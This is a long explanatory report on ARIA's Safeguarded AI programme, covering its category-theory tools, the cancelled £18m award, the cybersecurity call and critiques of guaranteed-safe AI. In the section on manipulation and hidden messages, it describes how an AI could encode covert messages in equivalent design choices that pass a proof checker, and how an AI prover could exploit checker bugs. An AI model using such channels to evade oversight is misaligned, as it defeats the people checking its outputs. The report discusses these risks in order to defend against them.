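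By July 2026 Cuffaro had connected the two programs and prepared a live demonstration, but mathematicians still lacked a precise account of the kind of instance he needed. CatColab therefore stores the equations without checking their types. In Decapodes, some quantities belong to the points of a mesh and others to its edges, and CatColab would not flag an equation that added a point quantity to an edge quantity.

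CatColab is still changing quickly. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) described it as an early alpha, and a later copy of the *CatColab* code carries a warning against storing anything critical or sensitive. The June 2026 release added a history for every model, with undo and redo. Topos had announced no newer release by 9 November.

### Software for writing and checking proofs

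In its software call, ARIA asked for much more than CatColab provides. The software was to check proofs in several existing formats, including SMT solver output, neural network certificates and Lean proofs.

Several teams have worked on a shared project called Geolog. *An introduction to the geolog project* (Lynch, 2026) says it has "ambitious goals and some controversial theses". The name comes from geometric logic, which suits databases because its rules have the simple form "if certain facts hold, then certain other facts hold or certain things exist". For example, a rule might be "if x is a hospital, then there is a power line y that supplies x". A procedure called the chase applies such rules to the stored facts. When it finds a hospital without a line, it adds a placeholder line, then applies any rules about lines, and continues until every rule holds. Everything it adds follows from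 the facts and the rules, so the same procedure can fill in a database and search for a proof. It may run forever if the rules keep requiring new things.

Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* is a prototype that anyone can install. Users type in definitions, such as that of a graph, and the program stores them. According to the introduction to the code, Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the introduction and nearly all of the project. Using AI is a quick way to test a design, but Dalrymple wanted a human-written proof checker, so somebody would have to replace or carefully audit AI-written code before relying on it for that purpose. The prototype is suitable only for research and teaching, according to unsigned notes in a copy of the code at Obsidian Systems: its Petri net examples are toy ones, its Lean proofs are unfinished, and it doesn't support transactions, which databases use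 to make a group of changes succeed or fail together.

In July 2026 Dalrymple described another program, which the interview's notes call Kolm, as the planned proof assistant for the whole programme. It is a database spread over many computers that checks proofs piece by piece while people or AI systems write them. He expects progress to come from "a million geniuses in a data center" working together rather than from one supreme intellect, so the program has to make collaboration easy. The plan is to let Lean users call on Kolm and to let Kolm accept theorems that Lean has already checked. Accepting them saves work but means trusting Lean's checker as well as Kolm's. At the time, programmers had only begun to write the code.

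A different experiment, alifib, is a language that treats string diagrams as programs. Ink & Switch, a software research group that ARIA funds, presents it in an online notebook for the programme. The computer stores, checks and runs the diagram itself, whereas in most software the diagram illustrates some code. Alifib is also an interactive proof assistant.

In a related theory project, led by Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification wanted to develop a type theory in which people could program directly with the concepts of category theory. A functor between two kinds of model must preserve composition, meaning that translating two steps and then joining them gives the same result as joining them first and then translating. In most programming languages, somebody can call a translation a functor, but the compiler usually can't check that it follows this rule. A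 suitable type theory would reject a translation that broke it. The project is now closed, but ARIA still wants software of this kind. Baez reported that Amar Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would probably build a "categorical core" for the same purpose, and in November 2026 Topos was advertising for a type theorist in Berkeley.

At the University of Michigan, Cyrus Omar, Andrew Blinn and Thomas Porter lead a project on working with AI agents in a typed programming environment. Omar's group had already developed Hazel, an environment in which unfinished programs have an exact meaning. Each missing part is treated as a hole with a type. If a grid controller has a hole that takes a frequency and must return a number of megawatts, an AI assistant can look up the required type, and the type checker rejects code that returns "yes" or "no" instead. Types alone don't show that the number of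 megawatts is safe, so the engineer still needs a specification and a proof.

ARIA also wanted programs that perform category-theory operations on graphics processors, which apply the same simple step to thousands of numbers at once. A string diagram suits such a chip if the software stores it as lists of numbered wires. Suppose one diagram has wires 0 to 4, another has wires 0 to 3, and the last wire of the first joins the first wire of the second. The program adds 5 to every number in the second diagram, then replaces 5 with 4. The processor can renumber all the wires at the same time, however large the diagrams are. Neural networks consist of big arrays of numbers, and Ammann wants the language to keep these arrays visible so that programs can use them in the same way.

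### A database for many AI agents

In her 2026 plan, Ammann treats AI agents as the main users of all this software. Existing proof assistants are designed for people who write text files, while she wants to store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects in a database. An agent could look up which components depend on a certain power line without reading the whole model as text. Each agent would work on its own copy and exchange changes later, so thousands of agents could try different approaches without waiting for one another. The database would also keep failed attempts as a record of how a result was reached.

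Merging shows why structure matters. Suppose a line can carry 30 megawatts and customers draw 20. One agent connects a factory that draws 6, and another connects a charging station that draws 7. Either change alone stays within the limit, with a total of 26 or 27, but together they bring the total to 33. If the agents edited different lines of a text file, ordinary version control would merge their changes without reporting a conflict. Under Ammann's design, the merge fails and the conflict report identifies the violated limit.

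The database would also reject any change that requires a proof but lacks one. Checking a proof and checking that data obey the database's rules would become the same operation. Every theorem in the database would then be true, if the checker works and its axioms hold. To keep this fast, the software would check only what a change affects.

The power line example also shows a difficulty in combining these goals. Each agent had a valid proof for its own copy, but those proofs don't guarantee that the merged copy is safe. One remedy is to give each agent an allowance in advance, much like an assumption in assume-guarantee reasoning. If each may add at most 5 megawatts, their changes are always safe together and need no further check. But an agent that needed to add 6 would have to request a larger allowance, even if the other had added nothing.

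Ink & Switch are working on this layer of the software. They maintain Automerge, a program that combines people's changes to separate copies of a document, and CatColab already stores its models in Automerge's format. Their *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, an appeal for working capital, describes a 30-month project with three parts. GAIOS is to be an operating system in which people and language models work together on safety-critical tasks. For Geolog, the group is designing encrypted, auditable storage with access control. Clearcut is meant to give the programme's mathematicians better tools for working together.

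The appeal calls failure to achieve every goal of the programme "the likely outcome". Ink & Switch argue that the open-source components will be valuable anyway. Automerge supports this argument, since CatColab depends on it whether or not anyone builds a gatekeeper.

### Getting modellers to switch

Epidemiology gives an early indication of how hard it is to attract users. Epidemiologists already use stock and flow diagrams, in which a stock is a quantity, such as the number of infected people, and a flow moves part of it elsewhere. In 2022 Baez, Xiaoyan Li, Libkind, Nathaniel Osgood and Patterson published a method for joining these diagrams, and Topos Institute's *Collaborative modelling* lists the work among its publications. The StockFlow package implements the method in Julia, and in June 2026 CatColab added a way to join the diagrams in the browser.

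One team might model an epidemic in which each infected person infects 0.4 others a day at the start and 20 per cent of infected people recover each day. One case then leads to 0.4/0.2 = 2 more. Another team might model hospitals, with 5 per cent of infected people entering isolation wards each day. The teams can join their models at the stock of infected people without either team editing its own diagram. People then leave that stock at a total rate of 25 per cent a day, so one case leads to 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 more.

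But if the first team's 20 per cent figure already included people who went to hospital, the joined model counts them twice, and the true number is still 2. The diagrams still fit together, so the software can't find the mistake unless the teams have recorded what their figures include.

An epidemiologist with a working model therefore has to learn a new program, and someone must rebuild the model in it, check that it reproduces the old results and state the assumptions that the old code left implicit. The benefit comes later, when another team wants to connect its model or replace a part, and it may go mostly to that team. A person who needs a forecast next week has little reason to make the effort. AI assistants could make the rebuilding easier, and in September 2026 Patterson began a series of posts on using them for formal modelling. People who know the disease would still have to spend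 time checking the assumptions.

Topos has begun to look for users outside mathematics. It offers paid technical help with applying the software, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab*, and planned a workshop on modelling for global health. In January 2026 Topos wrote that CatColab was far enough along to start serious conversations with experts in other fields. That was 15 months after CatColab's launch and more than three years after the paper on stock and flow diagrams, so the developers had built a good deal before finding out in detail what practitioners wanted.

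Ink & Switch's notebook instead starts from particular industries, with examples of a supply chain for industrial gas, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. The models are coloured Petri nets, in which tokens carry data. Here the data can change continuously and at random. A truck's token might hold its position and fuel level, and an event could fire when the truck reaches a depot. Master is building related tools for coloured Petri nets as one of the programme's example applications. A logistics company can judge these tools by whether its trucks arrive on time and use less fuel, which is easier to justify to a manager than the future benefit of a model that can be combined with other people's.

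## The change of plan in November 2025

Late in 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's largest award, £18m for a non-profit that would train specialised AI for the toolkit. In 2026 it also dropped the second phase of the applications strand, worth about £8.4m, in which teams would have built products for fields such as power grids and drug supply. Together, these made up about 45 per cent of the programme's £59m.

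### How ARIA stopped the £18m award

Applications for the award opened on 25 June 2025 and were due to close on 1 October. ARIA's machine-learning call required a proposal of up to 50 pages and at least £3.6m in conditional funding from other sources. Up to five teams had already spent three and a half months preparing proposals at ARIA's expense.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that he then told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer he would more likely than not pick no team at all. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that he could, and quickly agreed. ARIA's chief executive then approved the idea on a call. Dalrymple said that applications were close to closing, so the conversation probably took place around the end of September.

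Dalrymple's first reason was that general-purpose AI models would soon have many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop. He based this on the trend in frontier models, the last four or five of which had all done better than he expected, both in his own judgement and on a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

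METR's tasks involve programming in general, so they are only indirect evidence about proofs. ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026 cites a more direct test, a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models, with no training for ARIA's toolkit, received only the specification and had to write a program with a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the proof.

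The machine-learning call had allowed for the possibility that general progress in AI would leave little for an £18m team to do. Applicants had to measure how well existing tools performed, then forecast how much of any improvement would come from that progress and how much from their own work.

Dalrymple's other reason was that he now expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to produce useful results sooner. Software gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure, because engineers can attack a new program the day it is finished, whereas a grid operator may need years of trials before trusting a new controller. As a first demonstration, he suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use for data that used to travel along dedicated wires.

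Better AI models don't replace everything that ARIA gave up. The award was also meant to create a UK non-profit with strong cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to ensure that the organisation used its AI in the interests of society. Frontier AI companies don't have to adopt that structure. The new organisation would also have approved the requirements for the toolkit's software and taken over maintenance of the code in 2027. Ammann's revised plan lists who will maintain the tools after the programme ends as an unsolved problem.

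The original plan also included training neural controllers to be easy to verify, a task less certain to be solved without dedicated work. AI models' scores for writing programs are weak evidence of how well they would do it. AI agents may be able to run such training, but somebody still has to find a method that works on large systems.

### Two assumptions that ARIA gave up

ARIA announced the second cancellation on its programme page in early 2026. It said the applications strand was meant to demonstrate a way of using AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. This would reduce the danger from AI only if people couldn't easily get an equally powerful model without safeguards. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

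A gatekeeper on a power grid's AI controller can protect the grid from the controller's mistakes, but not from an attacker who downloads another model and uses it to break into the grid's computers. Once such models are freely available, securing those computers becomes more urgent than perfecting the controller.

The original plan also relied on governments and companies agreeing to run superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA thus treats the assumption about open availability as refuted and the agreement as improbable, but offers little evidence for either judgement beyond the speed of AI progress. Both judgements make verified software more attractive, because a hospital or water company can install it without waiting for AI developers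 to agree.

Teams in the first phase of applications could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and begun working with industrial partners. Dalrymple had brought the applications call forward in 2024, after feedback that the programme needed to understand its users early.

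Under the old timetable, ARIA would have chosen two to four fields in July 2026, and teams would have delivered products or working pilots by the end of 2027. Those pilots would have shown whether a grid operator or a drug company was willing to rely on a certified AI controller. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve and may open another applications call in 2027, but the programme is due to end that December, which would leave little time for a pilot.

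### The plans of 2024 and 2026

| | Dalrymple's plan, 2024 | Ammann's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that AI can run critical systems under safety guarantees, and build support for using powerful AI only in this way | Let verification keep up with the software and designs that AI produces |
| Main users | Experts in fields such as energy, with AI assistants | Fleets of AI agents, with small human teams steering and auditing them |
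| First application | Physical systems, such as grids, supply chains or mobile networks | Cybersecurity |
| Economic value sought | Billions of pounds in total from full deployment in one field | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year in mature use |
| Place of category theory | A way to join models written in many languages | Still the main "bet" for the common modelling language |
| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

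The economic targets are close, since £300m a year for ten years is £3bn before discounting. The aim has changed much more. Dalrymple wanted to control what a powerful AI system could do, while Ammann mainly wants to protect the things it might damage and to check what it produces. Her plan can succeed even if most AI companies ignore it, but it does less to constrain their models.

The change of users affects the mathematicians most directly. A language for energy experts has to be pleasant to read and write, while one for AI agents mainly has to be easy for software to search, change and check. People remain responsible for the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these as AI takes over the proofs. The parts that people audit therefore still have to be readable.

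Category theory remained in the theory strand but lost much of its connection to the first application. Software that controls access to a network follows exact rules, so verifying it requires no model of wind or human behaviour. Existing tools can do this, and the cybersecurity teams can choose which to use. If the teams succeed, they will show that AI reduces the work formal methods require, but not that engineers need double categories or named unknowns.

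### A new director

Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann in early 2026, after almost three years as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), dated 30 April, calls the handover recent. Kathleen Fisher was already ARIA's chief executive when she interviewed them both to mark it. ARIA says she took up that post in February, so the handover probably happened between February and April.

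ARIA's directors usually serve for three years, with the option of two more. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Ammann had worked on the programme from the beginning and had taken part in the conversation that ended the £18m award, so her plan continues a change that she and Dalrymple had begun.

### The cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20m to test whether AI could make formal verification practical for software that people actually use. AI was making attacks easier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. An attacker needs only one usable chain of weaknesses, so defenders normally have to fix every one. ARIA argues that proof can reverse this advantage, because a program that can only do what its specification allows has no unintended behaviour for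 an attacker to exploit.

The argument covers only attacks that work by sending data to running code. It excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and spying on a chip's power use or timing. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Perfect software would therefore leave most of that cost, though defenders could then concentrate on the remaining threats.

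ARIA planned to fund two kinds of team:

| Track | Number of teams | Funding per team | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Teams | 3 to 6 | £2.5m to £3.5m | Build software and prove its main security properties |
| Red Team | 1 | £2m to £3m | Try to break every Blue Team's software |

The work runs in eight-week cycles. Blue Teams build software and proofs for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for a week, and the Blue Teams use the last week to study the results and choose a harder target. The Red Team can watch the software being developed, so it doesn't have to guess how the software works. ARIA expects each Blue Team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Teams may keep ownership of their software but must publish the specifications and proofs, because outsiders can't otherwise judge what a guarantee means.

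One suggested target is the software that decides which devices on a private network may connect to each other. The team would have to prove, for example, that once an administrator cancels a lost laptop's access, no later sequence of key changes, policy updates or new registrations lets the laptop back in without approval.

ARIA also invited teams to verify proof checkers. An AI under pressure to produce proofs may find a bug that makes a checker accept a false proof, which would cast doubt on every guarantee that depends on that checker.

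By early December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open to further Blue Teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect listed 31 October as the latest cut-off for proposals.

The budgets no longer add up to the £59m total that ARIA still gives. If ARIA spent everything it had planned for the other strands and moved the whole £18m to tooling, the £22m would bring the programme to about £69m. ARIA must therefore have spent less elsewhere, used some of the £18m for cybersecurity, or added money.

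### What HACMS proved and what attackers could not do

Dalrymple and Ammann both cite HACMS as their precedent. In this DARPA programme, researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of drones, cars and helicopters, including a manned helicopter. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results. Fisher led the programme before she came to ARIA, so the account comes from people with a stake in its success, but professional testers carried out the attacks on the software, and the drone's code is public.

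At the start, the attackers had six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, and all its source code. They managed to connect to it in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly it themselves. The researchers then rewrote much of the software, partly in a new language that rules out memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for a message. They proved three properties of the new system:

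- It has no memory errors for an attacker to exploit.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the drone eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The last property doesn't prevent jamming, which stops messages from reaching the drone. The attackers again had six weeks and the full source code, but this time they found no way to disrupt the drone wirelessly.

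The next test was more realistic, because few owners can replace all the software in a vehicle. The researchers deliberately put an unverified camera program on the same computer as the drone's communication software. Engineers at Boeing used a similar setup on the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. In both vehicles, the seL4 microkernel kept the unverified programs apart from the critical ones.

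A microkernel controls which programs may use which parts of memory and which may communicate. The developers of seL4 proved that its code does what its specification requires, that it enforces its access rules, and that an engineer can configure it to stop separate programs from interfering with each other. They also showed that the compiled code has the same meaning as the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

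This time the attackers received full administrator rights over the unverified part, as if they had already broken in. During one flight they destroyed the drone's camera program, but the drone kept flying normally. In six weeks they could neither escape from the unverified part nor break into either vehicle from outside. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In the final phase, researchers added a verified limit on where the helicopter could fly, and malware introduced by a disloyal maintenance worker or inside a camera failed to take it past that limit.

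These results assume that the hardware works correctly, and the wireless tests excluded physical attacks. Bugs found in CompCert, a verified C compiler, show why such assumptions matter. A team led by the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part the proof didn't yet cover and in the model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, the team still hadn't found the kind of errors in CompCert's verified middle stages that it had found in every other compiler.

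The effort that went into seL4 explains why few companies have followed the example. It has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues report that design and programming took two person-years, the proof eleven, and research on the tools another nine. ARIA's call gives 27 person-years, a figure that evidently includes more of the work. At eleven person-years for 10,000 lines, a proof of the same strength for the drone's 80,000 lines of high-assurance code would have taken about 88 person-years. The HACMS researchers reduced the work by proving weaker properties for most of the software.

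HACMS is good evidence for choosing cybersecurity, but none of these results needed ARIA's categorical theory. One HACMS tool used assume-guarantee contracts to combine proofs about components, as Capucci and Myers do, but it relied on established methods.

### AI-written proofs and the case for another language

When Dalrymple stopped the £18m award, he was betting that general AI models would soon be able to write difficult formal proofs. A specialised system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, had already done so. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025), which is on Ammann's reading list, describes how AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, taking up to about three days for some of them. Google DeepMind had trained AlphaProof specifically to write Lean proofs, so its success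 doesn't show that general models would learn to do this by default. The benchmark in ARIA's cybersecurity call is better evidence that they would.

AI provers make the toolkit more useful. Most of the work on seL4 went into the proof, and AI could do much of that. As proofs take less human effort, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove, and a good language for models and specifications would help with that.

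However, Olympiad problems have short, exact statements. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can write a concise definition of a correct microkernel, and a grid also needs a world model. AlphaProof's results are therefore much stronger evidence for the bet on AI provers than for the idea that engineers can describe the world accurately enough to use those provers.

AI's success with Lean also makes it harder to justify a new proof language. Mathematicians can already define probability distributions, supermartingales and double categories in Lean. AI models have learned from a large body of Lean proofs and can build on Lean's library of formal mathematics, while a new language would start with neither. Any new proof checker would need to be examined for bugs as carefully as ARIA wants existing ones to be.

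Dalrymple had hoped that AI companies would use the toolkit to train their models. A proof checker gives better feedback than ordinary software tests, because a model can sometimes pass those with a program that works only for the tested cases. But Lean can already provide such feedback. Using the toolkit for training would also make AI models more capable, which was one of the concerns mathematicians raised when they debated joining the programme.

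Ammann argues for new infrastructure mainly because she expects fleets of agents to work on models and proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. If every step had to pass through one checker in sequence, the agents would spend much of their time waiting, so she wants many checks to run in parallel, close to the AI models that write the proofs. She also wants to store neural certificates with the world models they apply to, along with the counterexamples from failed attempts. Solving Olympiad problems in Lean doesn't show that Lean could meet these requirements.

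Most of these needs concern storage, collaboration and speed, and programmers could meet many of them without inventing another logic. They could write ARIA's definitions as a Lean library, add a layer of readable diagrams, and use specialised programs to check large numerical certificates. Even if ARIA builds a separate checker, Dalrymple's plan for the toolkit and Lean to accept each other's theorems would preserve some of the advantages of building on Lean.

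ARIA could settle much of the question by experiment. It could have the same AI agents verify the same system twice, once with a Lean library and once in the new language, and compare how much computing each attempt used and how long human auditors took to find a deliberate mistake in the specification. The new language would be worth having if it made the auditors' work substantially easier, even if Lean produced the proofs just as quickly.

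## Whether these guarantees can reach frontier AI

People who argue about whether mathematics can make frontier AI safe often mean different things. Some mean that researchers can prove a frontier model safe by analysing the network itself. Others mean only that researchers can prove things about what the model produces, such as a program or a small controller. A third group claims that powerful AI will be safe for society if people use only the outputs that come with proofs. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For instance, a country could run its grid on certified controllers while criminals use an unguarded model to attack its hospitals.

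### What ARIA has claimed

| Claim | ARIA in 2024 | ARIA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can prove a frontier model itself safe | No | No |
| They can prove what it produces safe | Yes, mainly controllers for physical systems | Yes, mainly software at first |
| Society will be safe if people use powerful AI only through proved outputs | Yes, if states and companies agree | No; proved outputs make society more resilient |

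When ARIA (2024) launched the programme, its then chief executive, Ilan Gur, spoke of systems "whose outputs can be verified and relied upon". The model itself could remain a black box. Other researchers have the more ambitious aim of verifying the model. The paper *Position* calls formal methods the principled foundation of safe AI, and the first use it lists is proving that a trained model has the desired safety properties.

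Readers could still reasonably take ARIA's original plan as a plan for frontier AI. The framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues focuses especially on systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence, and the gatekeeper was supposed to become the only way to use them. By May 2026, Ammann was making the narrower promise that verified software and designs would leave society less exposed to whatever AI does.

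Her plan also depends more openly on other people's safety research. A proof checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it, but it can't make an AI work hard or make it suggest a good specification. Ammann writes that the help ARIA can get from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and she lists whether to assume they will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030" as an open question. If they don't, the agents that are supposed to do most of the work may fail to do it.

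### Models of a messy world

The best-known written case against the approach is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Formal verification derives guarantees from fully specified rules and symbols. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. He was puzzled that leading advocates had mostly dismissed limits engineers had understood for decades.

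Small errors in starting conditions can grow. Suppose a thermometer is accurate to 0.1 degrees and errors in a weather forecast double every two days. After ten days, the error may be as large as 3.2 degrees. A proof about electricity demand that far ahead has to cover the whole range of possible temperatures, however good the equations are.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a harder example in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. To guarantee that something an AI designs won't harm the human body, engineers would need a model of the body. He thought building one would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry, and said that about 40 per cent of RNA is unknown.

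Ammann, who was already helping to run ARIA's programme, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Much of the argument below her post concerned sound overapproximations, which are models that allow everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. Such a model can leave out most of the detail and still support a valid proof. For example, "the battery responds within one to five seconds" is sound if every battery responds within that range, whatever its chemistry.

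A sound model can still be useless. The statement "The battery responds at some point" is true of every battery, so it can't be used to rule out a blackout. One critic in the discussion of Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find overapproximations that were both sound and informative, or verify nontrivial safety properties.

Dickson's objection is too strong for power grids, where engineers already know useful limits on how generators and batteries behave, but it is much more convincing for the human body. It therefore restricts the approach to certain fields rather than defeating it. Dalrymple's examples, such as grids and supply chains, came mostly from the more favourable fields. But people worry about frontier AI largely because it might design a pathogen or persuade people to do something harmful, and nobody has useful limits for either.

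Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, replied differently in the comments on Dickson's post. Sceptics often cite the halting problem, the theorem that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. Omohundro answered that engineers don't have to verify every program, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. This works for a controller built from scratch, but not for people, cells or the weather, which nobody designed to be verifiable. Another commenter, who strongly supported shipping programs with proofs, still found the proposals Dickson was criticising "wildly unrealistic".

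The guarantee assumes that the world model is accurate, and ARIA's monitor is supposed to check that assumption while the system runs. The critic who called the claims risible liked the monitoring but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This misunderstands the guarantee, which holds only if the assumption does. Similarly, a lift certified for eight people still needs a sensor that stops it from moving with twelve inside.

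The US standards agency NIST (2026) has also argued that operators should monitor and update AI systems continuously. It based this argument on a mathematical proof it published in June 2026, which applies the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

### Manipulation and hidden messages

Ammann wrote that the approach was meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter replied that he expected the approach to fail in exactly this case. He asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it.

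Dalrymple's answer was to avoid having the AI converse with people. An AI that only designs a battery controller, for example, affects people's minds mainly by helping to keep their electricity on. He wanted the system to influence people only by achieving goals they had agreed on in advance. A critic replied that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, and that he wanted more assurance than this from something called "guaranteed safe".

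One indirect route is to hide a message in a design. Suppose a controller's schedule contains 1,000 moments at which either of two identical batteries could discharge, with the same effect on the grid. By choosing the first battery for 0 and the second for 1, the AI can encode 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Every version of the schedule meets the specification, so the proof checker accepts whichever one the AI picks. The message might be meant for an engineer who studies the schedule or for another copy of the AI.

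Dalrymple recognised this danger. He expected that training could discourage the AI from favouring solutions that carry messages, and he wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025. It would have resembled the "sleeper agents" work, in which researchers trained models to hide bad behaviour and then tested whether safety training removed it. The experiment would have fitted most naturally in the machine-learning strand, which ARIA cancelled in November 2025.

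A simple program can close part of the gap. If the operator's software always rewrites a schedule so that the lower-numbered battery discharges first, those 1,000 choices disappear. Software can do this only for choices that somebody has recognised as equivalent, and a complicated design contains many unrecognised ones. The commenter who raised the problem of psychology suggested a stricter rule, which is to use the AI only where the specification is sound and allows only one answer. Multiplying two numbers meets this condition, but most engineering problems don't.

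He also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain under such a rule. The answer matters to ARIA's original case because, in Dalrymple's game-theoretic model, safeguarded systems had to capture more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. The gatekeeper reduces manipulation by ruling out every use in which people talk to the AI.

### Networks too large to verify

The 2024 theory call said that ARIA's language could, ideally, represent a neural network with a hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without treating it as a black box. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, or 1,750 times as many, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion, or 10,000 times as many. Most frontier developers no longer publish the size of their models.

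Representing a network is also much easier than proving something about it. At two bytes per parameter, a hundred million parameters take up 200 megabytes and a trillion take up two terabytes, which a server can easily store. But in a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the network follows a different formula for each combination of on and off neurons. Thirteen neurons allow up to 2^13 = 8,192 combinations. With 300 neurons, the possible combinations outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Verification software groups cases to avoid listing them all, but its estimates become looser with every layer. The largest designs that ARIA's teams have certified are still single hardware modules of textbook size.

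Max Tegmark, another co-author of the framework paper, described a way around this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers from examples. An automated tool then extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program. The researchers translated the program into the verification language Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training examples. They could then use the program instead of the network.

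Tegmark called this a toy example and was preparing a benchmark with many more algorithms. The method works only if the network has learned something that a short program can express, such as addition. There may be no short program for summarising a contract or comforting a friend. An extracted program that reproduced everything a frontier model has learned might be as hard to understand as the model.

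Complexity theory gives another reason for caution. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, which means that no one knows a fast method that solves every case. But such results concern the hardest cases, and Omohundro's point applies here too, since engineers can try to build systems that avoid those cases.

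Alastair Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, spent 12 years mainly on formal methods before turning to fuzzing (testing software with random inputs). In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), he suggests that language models write proofs well because proof writing is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard puzzle. He is less optimistic about methods that search through a system's states automatically, because even a capable model can't reduce the number of states.

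AI has made proofs faster to produce. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic used an internal model to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The model took 11 days, while mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. Several dozen agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced six billion tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write), or about 200,000 tokens per theorem.

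The argument that large proofs will always take too much human labour is weaker now than it was in 2024. But the agents started with a precise theorem and Wiles's proof to follow. For a frontier model, nobody knows how to state "this network is honest" as a theorem, or whether the statement would be true, and faster provers don't remove that difficulty.

### Why a proof can't cover general conversation

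Developers can prove some things about a chatbot's answers. For example, they can prove that a filter removes every 16-digit number, including credit card numbers in that form. The filter would still let through a card number spelled out in words, and it couldn't detect misleading statements in the rest of the answer.

The sentence "You can stop taking the tablets now" may be good advice for one patient and fatal for another. A specification that distinguished the two cases would have to refer to the patient's illness, the drug and what the patient is likely to do next. The checker would then need a model of all these, and the objections about biology and psychology would apply again to every new topic a user raises.

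ARIA never solved the problem of extending these guarantees to conversation, and didn't plan to. ARIA says the old applications strand was meant to demonstrate a "deployment API", an interface through which other software uses a model, that would greatly reduce risk compared with the general-purpose chat API. A customer would have submitted a world model and a specification and received a controller with a certificate. The objection about conversation is therefore correct. Supporters can accept it and keep their claim about controllers, but they can't also present the approach as a safety method for the products most people use.

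### Verifying the software that runs a model

Researchers can verify the software that runs the model, which sits between the network and its outputs. ARIA listed this software as a possible target for verification in its cybersecurity call, and now funds Donaldson's project Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Its researchers are using AI and proof assistants to build verified software for serving language models to users.

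Businesses and governments now depend on this software. One company's query may run on the same graphics processor as another's, so a bug could reveal private data or let an attacker shut the service down. The software has an unusually clear specification, because a language model calculates the probabilities for the next token by applying a fixed mathematical function to its parameters and the preceding text. The simplest server would evaluate that function from scratch for each token. Real servers use shortcuts, and Keystone's researchers want to prove that the shortcuts don't change the answer.

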